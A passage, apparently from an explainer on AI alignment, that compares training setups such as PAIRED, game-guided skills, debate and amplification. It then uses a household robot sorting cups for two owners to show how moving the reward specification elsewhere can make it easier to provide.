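| PAIRED | Environment designer and two solvers | A large gap between the solvers, for the designer | The solvers' reward |
| Game-guided skills | Robot and its earlier versions | The rules of sumo, boxing or another game | Choice of game, then the person at the keys |
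| Debate | Two AI systems | The judge's verdict | The question and the judge |
| Amplification | No opponents | No winner | The person who combines the answers |

Moving the specification to another part of the process can still make it much easier to provide. Both owners want a robot that can grasp a cup, carry it and recover from a stumble, so an invented game can teach those skills before anyone specifies how to arrange the cupboards. Showing a robot one finished arrangement is also easier than writing a reward that works in every kitchen. Judging the robot's performance is easier than designing a reward for it when the recording shows faults clearly and they are obvious once somebody points them out.

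These advantages are smaller when the way the robot does the job matters more than the final arrangement, or when the judge cannot recognise a fault even with help. They are large for the cups, because a policy trained on Alice's goals might be able to fill either cupboard, and one photograph from each owner would specify which one to use.
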